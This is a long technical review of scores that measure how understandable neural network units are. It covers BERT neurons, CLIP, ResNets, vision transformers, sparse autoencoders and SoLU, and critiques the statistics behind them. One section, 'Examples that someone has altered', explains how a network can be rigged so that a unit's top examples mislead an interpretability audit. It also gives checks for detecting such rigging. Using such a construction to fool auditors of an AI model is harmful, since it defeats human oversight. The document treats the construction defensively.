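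To see how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. But the annotators saw only 25 sets of these top-activating sentences, and the average probably comes from far fewer than 25 neurons.

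The annotators also looked at random directions, which mix all 768 neurons with random weights. Both people judging a set of examples found a pattern in 82% of cases, about as often as for real neurons. So a clear theme among a neuron's strongest examples is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron, rather than any other direction, to represent something.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators who see patterns too readily, but mainly to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the sentence furthest along a given direction tends to have neighbours on the same subject. The datasets also occupy different regions, so the subject found furthest along that direction differs between datasets.

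Two-number vectors can show how this affects clarity. Suppose the first number is the neuron's activation, and the strongest examples lie near (5, 5) in one dataset and near (5, −5) in another. The neuron activates equally for both groups, but their vectors are at right angles. If the examples' embeddings are arranged the same way, clarity is close to 1 in each dataset, but pooling 15 examples from each lowers it to 0.48.

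Unusual inputs cause a related problem. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. Shared outliers would make the neurons' mean embeddings more similar and so raise a layer's redundancy score, even if the neurons differ on ordinary sentences. But removing the outliers did not make the illusion disappear.

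Some neurons did behave consistently. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. The 1.9% is far above chance, because a random ordering of five bands rises or falls steadily 1.7% of the time, so four independent orderings would all do so less than once in ten million.

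The researchers recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For the SemanticLens scores, this could mean computing a unit's mean embedding separately on each dataset and comparing the results. If a unit's embeddings from two datasets are no more alike than those of two random units, its theme depends on the dataset. The study covered only one language model, so how often this happens in image networks is unknown.

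### Weighting every image by its activation

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* avoids choosing a fixed number of examples. The program rescales a unit's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the rescaled activations of two images, their similarity counts with the weight aᵢaⱼ:

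MS = (sum of aᵢaⱼ · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i ≠ j) / (sum of aᵢaⱼ over all i ≠ j).

This is the expected similarity of two different images if the chance of drawing a pair is proportional to the product of their activations. In the earlier example of two cats and a car, the pairs have similarities of 0.96, 0 and 0.28. If the images' rescaled activations are 1, 1 and 0.5, the pair of cats has a weight of 1 and the other two pairs each have a weight of 0.5, so the MS is (0.96 + 0 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.55. Clarity, which doesn't weight pairs by activation, is 0.41.

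The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight, but the program can't be doing that. With that formula, adding 97 images with an activation of 0 to the example would reduce the score from 0.37 to 0.0002, yet the paper reports scores of up to 1.00 on a large dataset.

A dataset of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, but the program doesn't need to go through them. If u₁ to uₙ are the image vectors scaled to length 1, then

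MS = (‖sum of aᵢuᵢ‖² − sum of aᵢ²) / ((sum of aᵢ)² − sum of aᵢ²).

With weights of 1 for the top 30 images and 0 for the rest, this becomes the fast form of clarity.

The MS can detect a unit whose strongest activations share a theme but whose weaker ones are mixed. Suppose ten images of the same thing have a rescaled activation of 1, and a thousand unrelated images have 0.2. The clarity of the top ten is 1, but the MS is only 0.002. Each strong pair has 25 times the weight of a weak pair, but there are 11,000 times as many weak pairs. A researcher who considers weak activations to be noise will find this too harsh, so both scores are worth reporting. A large gap between them shows that the theme is limited to the strongest activations.

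The rescaling can distort the score when activations can be negative. Suppose 100 nearly identical images strongly activate a unit and the other 49,900 unrelated images leave it at 0. The MS is 1. If one of the unrelated images instead produces a negative activation as large in magnitude as the highest positive one, the rescaling turns 0 into 0.5. The rest of the unrelated images then count towards the score, and the MS falls almost to 0.

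In the paper's main comparison, CLIP's original neurons can have negative activations, while the sparse autoencoder features are zero for most images. The highest MS of any original neuron was 0.01, and some of the gap between these neurons and the features may come from the rescaling. Setting negative activations to zero before rescaling, and scoring the negative activations as a separate unit, would remove this effect.

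The user study described earlier, which found 79.0% agreement, does not test the weighting because participants saw only each unit's strongest images. Researchers could test it by showing people images drawn at random in proportion to their activations.

### What the embedding model treats as similar

Every similarity score relies on the embedding model capturing what the unit responds to. Dreyer and colleagues call this model a "semantic expert", but what it can capture depends on its training.

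Suppose an image's subject accounts for 90% of the squared length of its vector and its colour for 10%. The examples for a unit that responds to red might include a fire engine, a strawberry and a front door. They share only their colour, so their similarity is 0.1. A unit that responds to dogs of every colour would score 0.9, even though most people would recognise the theme of either unit at a glance.

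Even a strong general-purpose model can fail on ordinary photographs. For each of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's last block, Oikarinen and colleagues found the ImageNet category, narrow or broad, that best matched the neuron's activations. They then measured how well SigLIP could detect that category. The AUC was above 0.99 for 1,059 neurons but below 0.6, close to chance, for 217. SigLIP was given only the category's name, and it might do better when comparing images with each other. But a score that relied on SigLIP would be unreliable for about a tenth of the layer's neurons.

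An embedding model can also make a mixed unit look clear. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate huskies with snow, and one of its units responds to both. An embedding model trained on similar photographs may give huskies and empty snowfields similar vectors, and the unit will then get a high clarity score. This is a reason to use an embedding model trained differently from the network under study. The MonoSemanticity paper, for example, scores CLIP's neurons with DINOv2, though both models learned from photographs collected on the web.

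Comparing the scores with crowd workers' judgments won't always reveal these errors. With skin lesions, for instance, the two may agree only because workers without medical training and a general-purpose embedding model both miss the same distinction.

Researchers can test an embedding model with little effort by building example sets with known themes. One set might contain 30 red objects, another 30 striped surfaces, and a third 30 lesions with the same diagnosis. If the model gives the striped surfaces no higher clarity than random images, a low score for a unit in an early layer is little evidence that people can't understand the unit. The test needs no other neural network, and researchers can repeat it with a second embedding model.

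### What a unit does to the output

Clarity describes what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects the output. Earlier cases showed that similar stripes can support different answers, and that features with different examples can have the same effect. To find out what a unit does, researchers have to change its activation and watch the output.

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, combines both kinds of evidence in one number. InterpScore is the average of four scores for a neuron and the concept it supposedly detects:

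- **Selectivity** estimates the probability that a random image of the concept activates the neuron more than a random image of something else.
- **Causal impact** starts from the change in the network's output vector when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled. If the average change is x times the length of the vector, the score is 1 − e^(−x).
- **Robustness** compares the average activation on clean images with that on altered ones, such as noisy or shuffled versions. If the ratio is r, the score is the smaller of r and 1/r. Only altered images that people still recognise count.
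- **Human consistency** is the share of images in which people recognise the concept. It covers images that activate the neuron strongly, including synthetic ones.

Bocini tested ten neurons from one layer of a CLIP model, with 110 participants. These are the results for five of them:

| Concept | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
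| Mushrooms | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Arabic alphabet | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Fashion model | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Puppies | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Bocini chose ten neurons known to be selective, so all ten had a selectivity of almost exactly 1. The selectivity score therefore can't distinguish between them, although their other scores differ widely.

The mushroom neuron is easy to recognise but has the smallest effect on the output, while the fashion neuron has the largest effect and is harder to recognise. Across all ten neurons, the published values give a rank correlation of −0.14 between causal impact and human consistency. Ten neurons are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these results show that one score can't replace the other.

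Bocini also reports that the average of selectivity, causal impact and robustness predicts human consistency better than selectivity alone. The evidence for this is weak. The reported rank correlation is 0.33, which is not significant, and the values in the thesis's table give only about 0.09. The average also isn't independent of human ratings, because robustness counts only altered images that people recognise. The thesis reports a trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a correlation of −0.76, but the values in the table give 0.02. The thesis is more useful as a list of properties to measure than as evidence about how they are related.

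Averaging also means that a neuron that people recognise but that has no effect could get the same InterpScore as one with a large effect that nobody understands. Bocini recommends reporting the four scores next to the average. Even then, causal impact measures only how much the output changes, so it can't show whether the mushroom neuron makes the network more likely to answer "mushroom".

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to this question with an experiment on LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about pictures. The researchers attached a sparse autoencoder to the part of LLaVA that processes images. They showed LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high activation and asked for a one-word description. They used CLIP to compare the word with the 16 images that most activate the feature.

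Over 1,000 features, the average similarity was 0.212 without the intervention and 0.259 with it. Random pairs of images and category names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283, so the intervention moved the answers from about a quarter of the way up this range to about three quarters. On average, the features had roughly the effect that their strongest examples suggest, but many individual features could have had a different effect or none. The researchers also set each activation to 100, which may be far above its normal level.

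### Examples that someone has altered

The images shown for a unit can also be made misleading on purpose. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone can alter a network so that feature visualisation produces unrelated images for a unit, while the network's behaviour hardly changes. Later work extended this to the real photographs in a unit's example set.

A simple construction shows why this is possible. Suppose a unit has activation a. Someone adds a detector g that outputs 1 for 30 chosen photographs and 0 for everything else, changes the unit's activation to a + 100g, and adds a connection from the detector to the next layer that subtracts the extra amount. The network still gives the same answer for every image, but the unit's 30 strongest examples are now the chosen photographs. If these all show flamingos, the unit gets a high clarity score whatever it actually does.

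This matters most when a score is part of an audit, because a developer may want to hide a unit that responds to, say, a patient's skin colour in order to pass. Training a network for better scores could also make a unit's strongest examples misleading about what the unit does, even if nobody intends it.

The manipulation is easy to detect in this construction because the 30 photographs have activations above 100, while the next image may have an activation of 7. A more careful manipulator could avoid the jump, but the unit would still have to perform its original function on other images, and clarity scores for lower activation bands might reveal a different theme. Testing with images that the auditor chooses and doesn't reveal in advance also helps. A detector that has memorised 30 photographs won't respond to new ones, although one that recognises flamingos in general will.

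### Symptoms and checks

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The theme holds only for the strongest activations | High clarity but a low MS | Compute clarity in several activation bands |
| The theme depends on the dataset | The unit's mean embeddings from two datasets are no more alike than those of random units | Repeat the scoring on other datasets, and pool the examples |
| The embedding model misses the theme | People name a theme easily, but clarity is near chance | Score sets with known themes, and try a second embedding model |
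| The embedding model shares a bias with the network | High clarity, but an expert sees two or more themes | Use an embedding model with different training, and ask people who know the subject |
| The unit's effect doesn't match its theme | Silencing the unit changes unrelated answers, or none | Silence and amplify the unit, and record which answers change |
| Someone has altered the examples | A jump in activation just below the example set, or a different theme in lower bands | Use new images that the developer hasn't seen |

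## Comparing existing networks and sparse features by score

The MIS takes so little computation that Zimmermann and colleagues could score almost every unit in 835 image networks, more than 70 million units. Nearly all of these networks come from timm, a public library of pretrained image models. They differ in design and training data, but all were trained at least partly on ImageNet. The researchers left out each network's first and last layers and any unit whose activation never changes. These constant units make up more than 5% of all units in 22 of the networks, and 256 networks have none.

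### The survey of 835 networks

Networks' average MIS ranges from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Apart from a few networks at either end, the averages are very close together. If they were spread evenly, neighbours in the ranking would differ by about 0.0001, so a network's exact rank means little.

The best units score about equally well in every network, and most of the difference between networks comes from the worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores form two groups. One resembles the scores of an ordinary network, and the other lies just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. If the first group averages 0.90 and the second 0.55, a network with 29% of its units in the second group averages 0.80. Another network could have the same average because all its units are slightly worse. A researcher who wants to study particular units would probably prefer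 the network with two groups, so reporting the share of units near 0.5 as well as the average is useful.

Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to have a lower MIS. The paper reports a correlation of −0.5 and a rank correlation of −0.55 in its text, but −0.54 and −0.59 in its figure. With either correlation, a linear fit on accuracy explains less than a third of the variance in MIS. Many of the 835 networks are also closely related, including more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50, so they are not independent data points.

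Neither human study found a significant relationship with accuracy, but they may have covered too few networks to detect one. With the nine networks in the 2023 study, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be significant, so one of −0.5 would probably have been missed. With the six vision transformers in the other study, the threshold is about 0.81. In that study, Colin and colleagues found correlations with ImageNet accuracy of −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for both agreement and localizability. For image segmentation, the correlations were between −0.54 and −0.77, and for a test of grouping patches into objects they were close to zero. The paper concludes that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but a moderate negative relationship would fit most of these figures at least as well.

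### Layer type, depth and width

Linear layers have the highest average MIS in the survey, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences are small but statistically significant. For vision transformers, the researchers scored only the linear layers in the attention heads, so the survey leaves out much of what a transformer computes.

The gap between convolutional layers and batch normalisation is puzzling. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. If it directly follows a convolution, it keeps the order of the images by activation when the multiplier is positive and reverses it when negative. Reversing the order swaps the strongly and weakly activating images, which leaves the margin C₊ + C₋ − 2X unchanged. A channel should therefore have practically the same MIS before and after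 batch normalisation.

Something else must explain the gap. Some convolutions have no batch normalisation after them, some networks use batch normalisation elsewhere, and some software combines it with the activation function. In ResNet-50, where batch normalisation directly follows every convolution, Zimmermann and colleagues saw no general difference between the two layer types in how the MIS changed during training. The survey's ranking of layer types therefore probably reflects which networks use each type and where they place it.

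The MIS also varies with depth. It starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. When the researchers sorted the layers into 30 groups by depth, the correlation between a group's depth and its average MIS was about 0.85 for convolutional, linear and layer normalisation layers, and 0.77 for batch normalisation. Group normalisation showed no clear trend. Averaging within groups hides the variation between individual layers, so depth predicts a single layer's MIS much less well than it predicts a group's average.

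Superposition predicts that wider layers should be easier to understand, since features no longer have to share neurons. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and MIS was 0.94, and the rank correlation was 0.70. For batch normalisation layers, they were only 0.41 and 0.50. These figures come from five groups of layers, and five unrelated points produce a rank correlation of at least 0.70, positive or negative, nearly a quarter of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that width may be confounded with other properties, such as depth. They suggest widening layers to make a network more interpretable, but testing this would require training the same network in the same way at several widths, which a survey of existing networks doesn't do.

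### Scores over the course of training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed its average MIS after each epoch. The untrained network already scored above chance, and its units seemed to respond strongly to colour. After one epoch the average reached about 0.93, mainly because the later layers improved. It then declined for the rest of training, while accuracy rose.

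The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple features weakly related to the answer, such as a detector for blue, which helps a little with recognising fish. More complex features, which are harder for people to recognise, would later replace these. Some of the units whose MIS fell most fit this account, but the researchers don't regard the question as settled.

After one epoch, this ResNet-50 had a higher average MIS than any fully trained network in the survey, although it was still a poor classifier. Choosing networks by MIS alone would therefore favour ones that have barely learned their task, so a fair comparison needs networks of similar accuracy. Random weights can also produce units with a visible theme, so a researcher should score an untrained copy of the network as a baseline before attributing a high MIS to training.

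The SemanticLens results seem to point the other way. Dreyer and colleagues find that the units of ResNet50v2 are clearer and more specialised than those of ResNet50, which was trained less extensively. ResNet50 has the mop-and-Komondor unit described earlier, whereas ResNet50v2 has a unit for the Komondor alone. If a unit responds to one class, its examples can all come from that class, which raises its clarity. But "mop-like texture" is no harder to understand than "Komondor", so part of the gain in clarity may come from the units being more class-specific rather than easier for people to understand.

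Longer training alone does not reliably produce this gain. In the study's own 400-epoch training runs, clarity fell slightly in some networks. The two pretrained ResNets differ in training procedure as well as duration, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of duration.

The two scores also cover different parts of a network, since the MIS curve averages over nearly all layers while the SemanticLens comparison concentrates on layers near the output. Units near the output could become more specialised while units in the middle become more complex. Plotting both scores for every layer of one training run would show whether this happens. A check that takes less work would be to compare MIS layer by layer between two ResNet-50s in the survey. Both come from the Torchvision library and share an architecture, but one was trained with the original procedure and the other with the improved one.

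### ResNets and vision transformers

In the SemanticLens comparison of pretrained networks, ResNets have clearer units than vision transformers, larger networks have more redundancy, and narrow networks have more polysemanticity. Dreyer and colleagues also report that VGG-16 has several polysemantic units, while wider, more accurate networks tend to have specialised units with one meaning. The MIS survey found nearly the opposite, with more accurate networks tending to score lower. The choice of layers may again partly explain the difference.

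The result for narrow networks may come from having too few units to give every class its own. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units for 1,000 ImageNet classes, while that of a ResNet-50 has 2,048, enough for two per class. If this explanation is right, the same narrow network might have little polysemanticity on a task with ten classes. Some of the extra redundancy in larger networks follows from the formula itself, as explained earlier.

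At least two things besides the units themselves could cause the gap between ResNets and vision transformers. The cropping is cruder for transformers. Transformers also lack a ReLU, so the program scores the positive and negative ends of each unit separately. Suppose that after training only the positive ends have a theme, with a clarity of 0.5, and the negative ends have a clarity of 0.2. The transformer would then average 0.35, while a ResNet with equally clear positive ends would score 0.5 because its ReLU removes the negative ends. Scoring both ends of the ResNet's units just before the ReLU would show how much of the gap remains.

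The activation function may also affect what the units learn. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can make it useful for a network to represent a feature with a single neuron. Without such a function, a network can spread the same features across many neurons and separate them again in the next layer.

*Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions in a layer's activations. It scored the 256 units in a late convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, by whether they matched concepts that people had labelled. It then applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which keeps all the information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The number of interpretable units fell as the rotation grew, whereas it should have stayed about the same if neurons were no better than other directions.

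In BERT, by contrast, annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. If vision transformers are similar, their neurons could have low clarity even if the features the models represent are as clear as a ResNet's, and comparing neurons could not reveal this.

Dreyer and colleagues also compare two networks directly by measuring how well one covers the themes of the other. For each unit in network M, the program finds the most similar unit in network N, then averages these similarities:

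S(M → N) = (1/m) · (sum over the m units k of M of the largest similarity(k, j) with j in N).

The result depends on the direction of comparison. If M has units at 0° and 90° and N has one unit at 0°, then S(M → N) is 0.5 and S(N → M) is 1, because N's only unit has an exact match in M. A wider N gives each unit of M more candidates for a match, so this measure has the same problem with width as the redundancy score.

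### Do sparse features score higher than neurons?

Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to compare neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained a standard autoencoder and a variant called a gated autoencoder on one layer of GoogLeNet, with several settings for each. In the main text, they report no systematic difference between the original layer and the two kinds of autoencoder. But the layer already had an average MIS of 0.912, which left little room for improvement.

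The appendix reports a second experiment, on a ResNet-50 layer whose average MIS was only 0.854, which left more room for improvement. Standard autoencoders with ten times as many units did improve the score at every setting. The MIS was 0.892 with an average of 233 features active at once, 0.922 with 41, and 0.918 with 35.

The MIS also poorly measures the main benefit researchers hope for from sparse autoencoders, which is separating concepts that share a unit. If an autoencoder splits the earlier cat-and-car unit into a cat feature and a car feature, clarity rises from 0.48 to almost 1, but the MIS can rise by only 0.05 because it is already 0.95.

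In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested people directly. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments, two on ResNet-50 and one on VGG-16. Each experiment applied the two-choice matching test to 80 neurons and to a learned direction for each neuron.

The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of a sparse autoencoder. The program puts a layer's activations into a table A, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as

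A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z gives the amount of every direction in one image. No entry in either matrix may be negative. Suppose images of cats produce the activations (2, 1, 0) and images of cars produce (2, 0, 1), so the first neuron responds equally to both. NMF with two directions recovers (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), up to their lengths, which separates the cats from the cars.

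For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, found ten directions in its layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. People did better with these directions in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
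| VGG-16, matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the second and third experiments, the researchers made it harder to pass by recognising only the subject of the images, such as fish, when the unit actually responds to scales. They picked weak images from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or from related categories if necessary. After looking through the trials, they judged that this had only partly worked. Still, the advantage of the learned directions on ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so recognising the subject probably doesn't explain that advantage.

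The directions were as important as the neurons to ResNet-50's answers, and slightly more important to VGG-16's, according to a gradient-based estimate.

These results show that there is often a clearer direction near a given neuron, but not that all the features of a layer are clearer than its neurons, because people saw only one of the ten directions for each neuron. The program also fitted these directions to images that strongly activate one neuron, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to represent a layer's activations for all kinds of images. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

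The experiments offer some support for the depth trend in the MIS survey, mainly for learned directions, where the correlation with depth was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

### When the ranking depends on the units

The choice between neurons and learned directions can also change which network looks better. People did about equally well with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on neurons, but 3.6 points better with ResNet-50 on learned directions. The reported p-value of 0.016 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

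The human results are compatible with the MIS when both refer to neurons, although Colin and colleagues say that they contradict it. The MIS for neurons is 0.893 in VGG-16 and 0.874 in ResNet-50. People also did slightly better with neurons from VGG-16, but the difference was not significant.

To explain the change, the researchers applied the Hoyer index, used earlier for heatmaps, to the learned directions. The index is 1 for a direction that lies along a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over the whole layer. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16, so ResNet-50 spreads its features over more neurons. The preprint interprets this as greater superposition, but the abstract of the 2026 journal version says only that it is consistent with "potentially more superposed representations". The cautious wording is better because a network can spread features over several neurons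 even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparison is between the same layer of two networks with the same architecture, such as ResNet50 and ResNet50v2. The layers then share a width, activation function and cropping method, so any difference in the scores must come from training. Both networks must be scored with the same images, embedding model and rule for excluding inactive units. Checking how many classes appear in each unit's examples would show whether higher clarity only reflects specialisation.

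Comparing neurons with learned features from the same layer is also reasonable, but the scores should come with the number of features and the reconstruction error, because an autoencoder could score well by leaving out whatever is hardest to understand. Clarity scores can be compared between networks of different widths, but comparing redundancy requires drawing the same number of units at random from each network. Averages over whole networks are less informative, because one network may have more of its units in layers that tend to score well.

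Small differences in score are best treated as ties. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ by 0.02 on the MIS, and tests with people found no clear difference in how understandable their neurons are. Such a gap can easily be statistically significant because each network has thousands of units, but a large sample doesn't remove the similarity model's errors.

The current scores aren't enough to rank convolutional networks against vision transformers. Ranking them would require learned features from both, the same cropping method, and human answers with each network's own baseline for elimination.

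## Training networks for better scores

A researcher who wants a more understandable network can train several with different settings and keep the one that scores best, or build the score into training so that every update to the weights pushes it up. Dreyer and colleagues did something close to the first, changing one training setting at a time and comparing the clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy of the finished networks. They did not use DINOv2, the embedding model behind the scores, during training.

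Using a score to choose among finished networks carries a modest risk. Suppose ten networks are equally easy to understand, and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of them will score about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Scoring the winner again with new images and another embedding model would expose most of this false gain. Training on a score is riskier because it adjusts millions of weights in whatever way raises the score, including by triggering scoring errors that no ordinary network would.

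Researchers can also select units instead of networks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes CB-SAE, a method that keeps the highest-scoring units of a sparse autoencoder, discards the rest and adds units for concepts that the user names. In a demonstration with an image generator, the retained units steered the pictures successfully more often than the discarded ones, which is some evidence that the scores identify useful units. However, discarding a low-scoring unit also discards whatever it represented.

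### A penalty on activations

Dreyer and colleagues trained a ResNet34, a ResNet50, and VGG-13 with and without batch normalisation for 100 epochs on a small part of ImageNet. The preprint describes 13 animal classes and 13 object classes but lists 37 in total.

In the most successful experiment, they added a penalty on the activations Z₁ to Zₖ of the penultimate layer:

loss = classification loss + λ · (|Z₁| + … + |Zₖ|) / k⁺,

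where k⁺ is the number of units with a nonzero activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is therefore the average activation of the active units. This is an odd choice for a sparsity penalty, because switching off a weak unit can increase it. With activations of 4, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 6/3 = 2. Without the two weak units, it is 4.

Training can still make the layer sparser. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current activations, and the slope of the penalty is λ/k⁺ for every active unit. The penalty therefore pushes all active units down equally at each step, and the weakest tend to reach zero first.

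The researchers compared λ = 80 with no penalty. All scores are percentages, with the unpenalised network first:

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 (BN) | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

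Clarity rose by 9 to 15 points in all four networks. Polysemanticity fell substantially in only two, and redundancy rose slightly in the VGG-13 with batch normalisation.

The preprint's other tables appear to include the same baseline settings, so they help show which changes are too small to matter. Across these tables, the baseline ResNet50's clarity ranges from 44.3 to 47.7 and its polysemanticity from 89.2 to 90.3. The gains in clarity are well outside this range, but the ResNet50's 1.6-point drop in polysemanticity is not much larger than the variation between baselines.

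### What else could raise clarity

The averages leave out units with almost no influence on the output, and the tables don't give the number that remained. Leaving these units out could explain part of the gain. Suppose half of a layer's units have a clarity of 0.6 and the other half 0.3, for an average of 0.45. If the penalty leaves the second half with almost no influence, the average rises to 0.6 even though no unit has become clearer. Redundancy would probably fall too, because each remaining unit has fewer others to resemble.

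The units may also have turned into detectors for whole classes. A ResNet34 has 512 units in its penultimate layer, far more than the number of classes in this experiment. If only one unit per class remains active, clarity is high and redundancy fairly low. If all 512 remain active and each responds to one class, clarity is just as high, but nearly every unit has several copies. The same penalty could therefore lower redundancy in one network and raise it in another. Counting the active units would test this explanation.

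Class detectors are easy to recognise, but they reveal little about how the network identifies the class. A useful baseline would be the clarity of the classifier's output units, which are designed to respond to one class each. If the penalised layer scores about the same and its units match the classes, the penalty may only have made the network classify the image one layer earlier.

The size of λ doesn't show how sparse the layer became. A network that guesses evenly among 37 classes has a classification loss of ln 37, or about 3.6. With λ = 80, active units with an average activation of 0.045 add a penalty of the same size. A network can reduce this penalty without changing its answers or its units' example sets by dividing all the activations in the layer by ten and multiplying the weights applied to them by ten.

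The preprint's tables also omit accuracy, so the clearer networks may have been worse classifiers. Participants in its user studies saw units from pretrained ResNets, not from these training experiments. The journal version, which Fraunhofer HHI lists as published on 14 August 2025, may include accuracy figures and further human tests.

### Dropout, task and augmentation

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations, here 40% of them, to zero during training. A feature stored in one unit is then lost 40% of the time, while a feature copied in two units is lost 16% of the time, and one copied in three units 6.4% of the time. Dropout therefore favors networks that store the same information in several units. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* reports that networks trained with dropout contain more redundant information and perform much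 better after damage. It measures redundancy with information theory, so its result doesn't depend on an embedding model.

In the experiments by Dreyer and colleagues, dropout raised the clarity of the plain VGG-13 from 41.8 to 47.1 and its redundancy from 81.6 to 85.1. In the VGG-13 with batch normalisation, dropout raised clarity from 35.5 to 39.6 and redundancy from 79.1 to 81.6. It changed each of the two ResNets' scores by at most one point.

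A comparison of example images suggests that clarity rose because units became more specific. One unit in the VGG-13 trained without dropout responds to feathers and sunsets, while the most similar unit in the network trained with dropout responds only to flamingo feathers. Most of the units the researchers compared differed in the same way.

Higher redundancy helps with some tasks and hinders others. People can get an overview of a layer faster if its 512 units share 100 themes. But removing a network's dependence on rulers in medical photographs is harder, because it requires finding every copy of the ruler detector.

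Networks trained only to distinguish animals from objects had lower clarity than networks trained to name the class. The difference was largest for the ResNet50, whose clarity was 29.8 on the simple task and 44.3 on the harder one. Redundancy was lower on the harder task in all four networks, while polysemanticity was higher in three of them. As with the Komondor unit, higher clarity doesn't necessarily mean that the units are easier to understand, since most people would immediately recognise a unit that responds to any animal.

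Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, had no consistent effect on clarity. Random cropping and flipping raised the clarity of the plain VGG-13 from 34.3 to 41.8, but changed that of the other three networks by no more than two points. Training beyond 100 epochs also made little difference.

### Softmax Linear Units

For human evidence that a change in training can make neurons easier to understand, the best source is an older study of language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers, which contain its ordinary neurons. The new function, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction that depends on the inputs of the whole layer:

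SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is far above all the others. In a layer of eight neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) form a vector of the same length, but each 2 shrinks to 0.44. A feature therefore loses most of its strength when it is spread over four neurons, but little when it is on a single neuron.

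In randomised, blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

On its own, SoLU made the models perform about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered this loss by adding a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, LayerNorm turns the values 0.44 and 0 into 1 and −1, the same numbers it would have produced from the original 2s and 0s. It therefore restores the spread-out feature that SoLU had weakened.

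The researchers examined activations before LayerNorm, where spread-out features are faint. They found theoretical and experimental evidence that SoLU may hide some features in this way, which would make them even harder to understand. They still consider SoLU a net gain because people can understand more neurons.

Clarity would be a poor measure of that trade-off because it uses only the strongest activations, and a hidden feature produces only weak ones. The score could therefore reflect the benefit without the drawback.

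LayerNorm also makes models harder to compare. It cancels the overall scale of a layer, so the denominator in SoLU has no effect on what the next layer receives. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model trained without the denominator would be identical except for the activations that people see before LayerNorm. Those activations determine a unit's examples, so two otherwise identical models could have different examples for the same unit.

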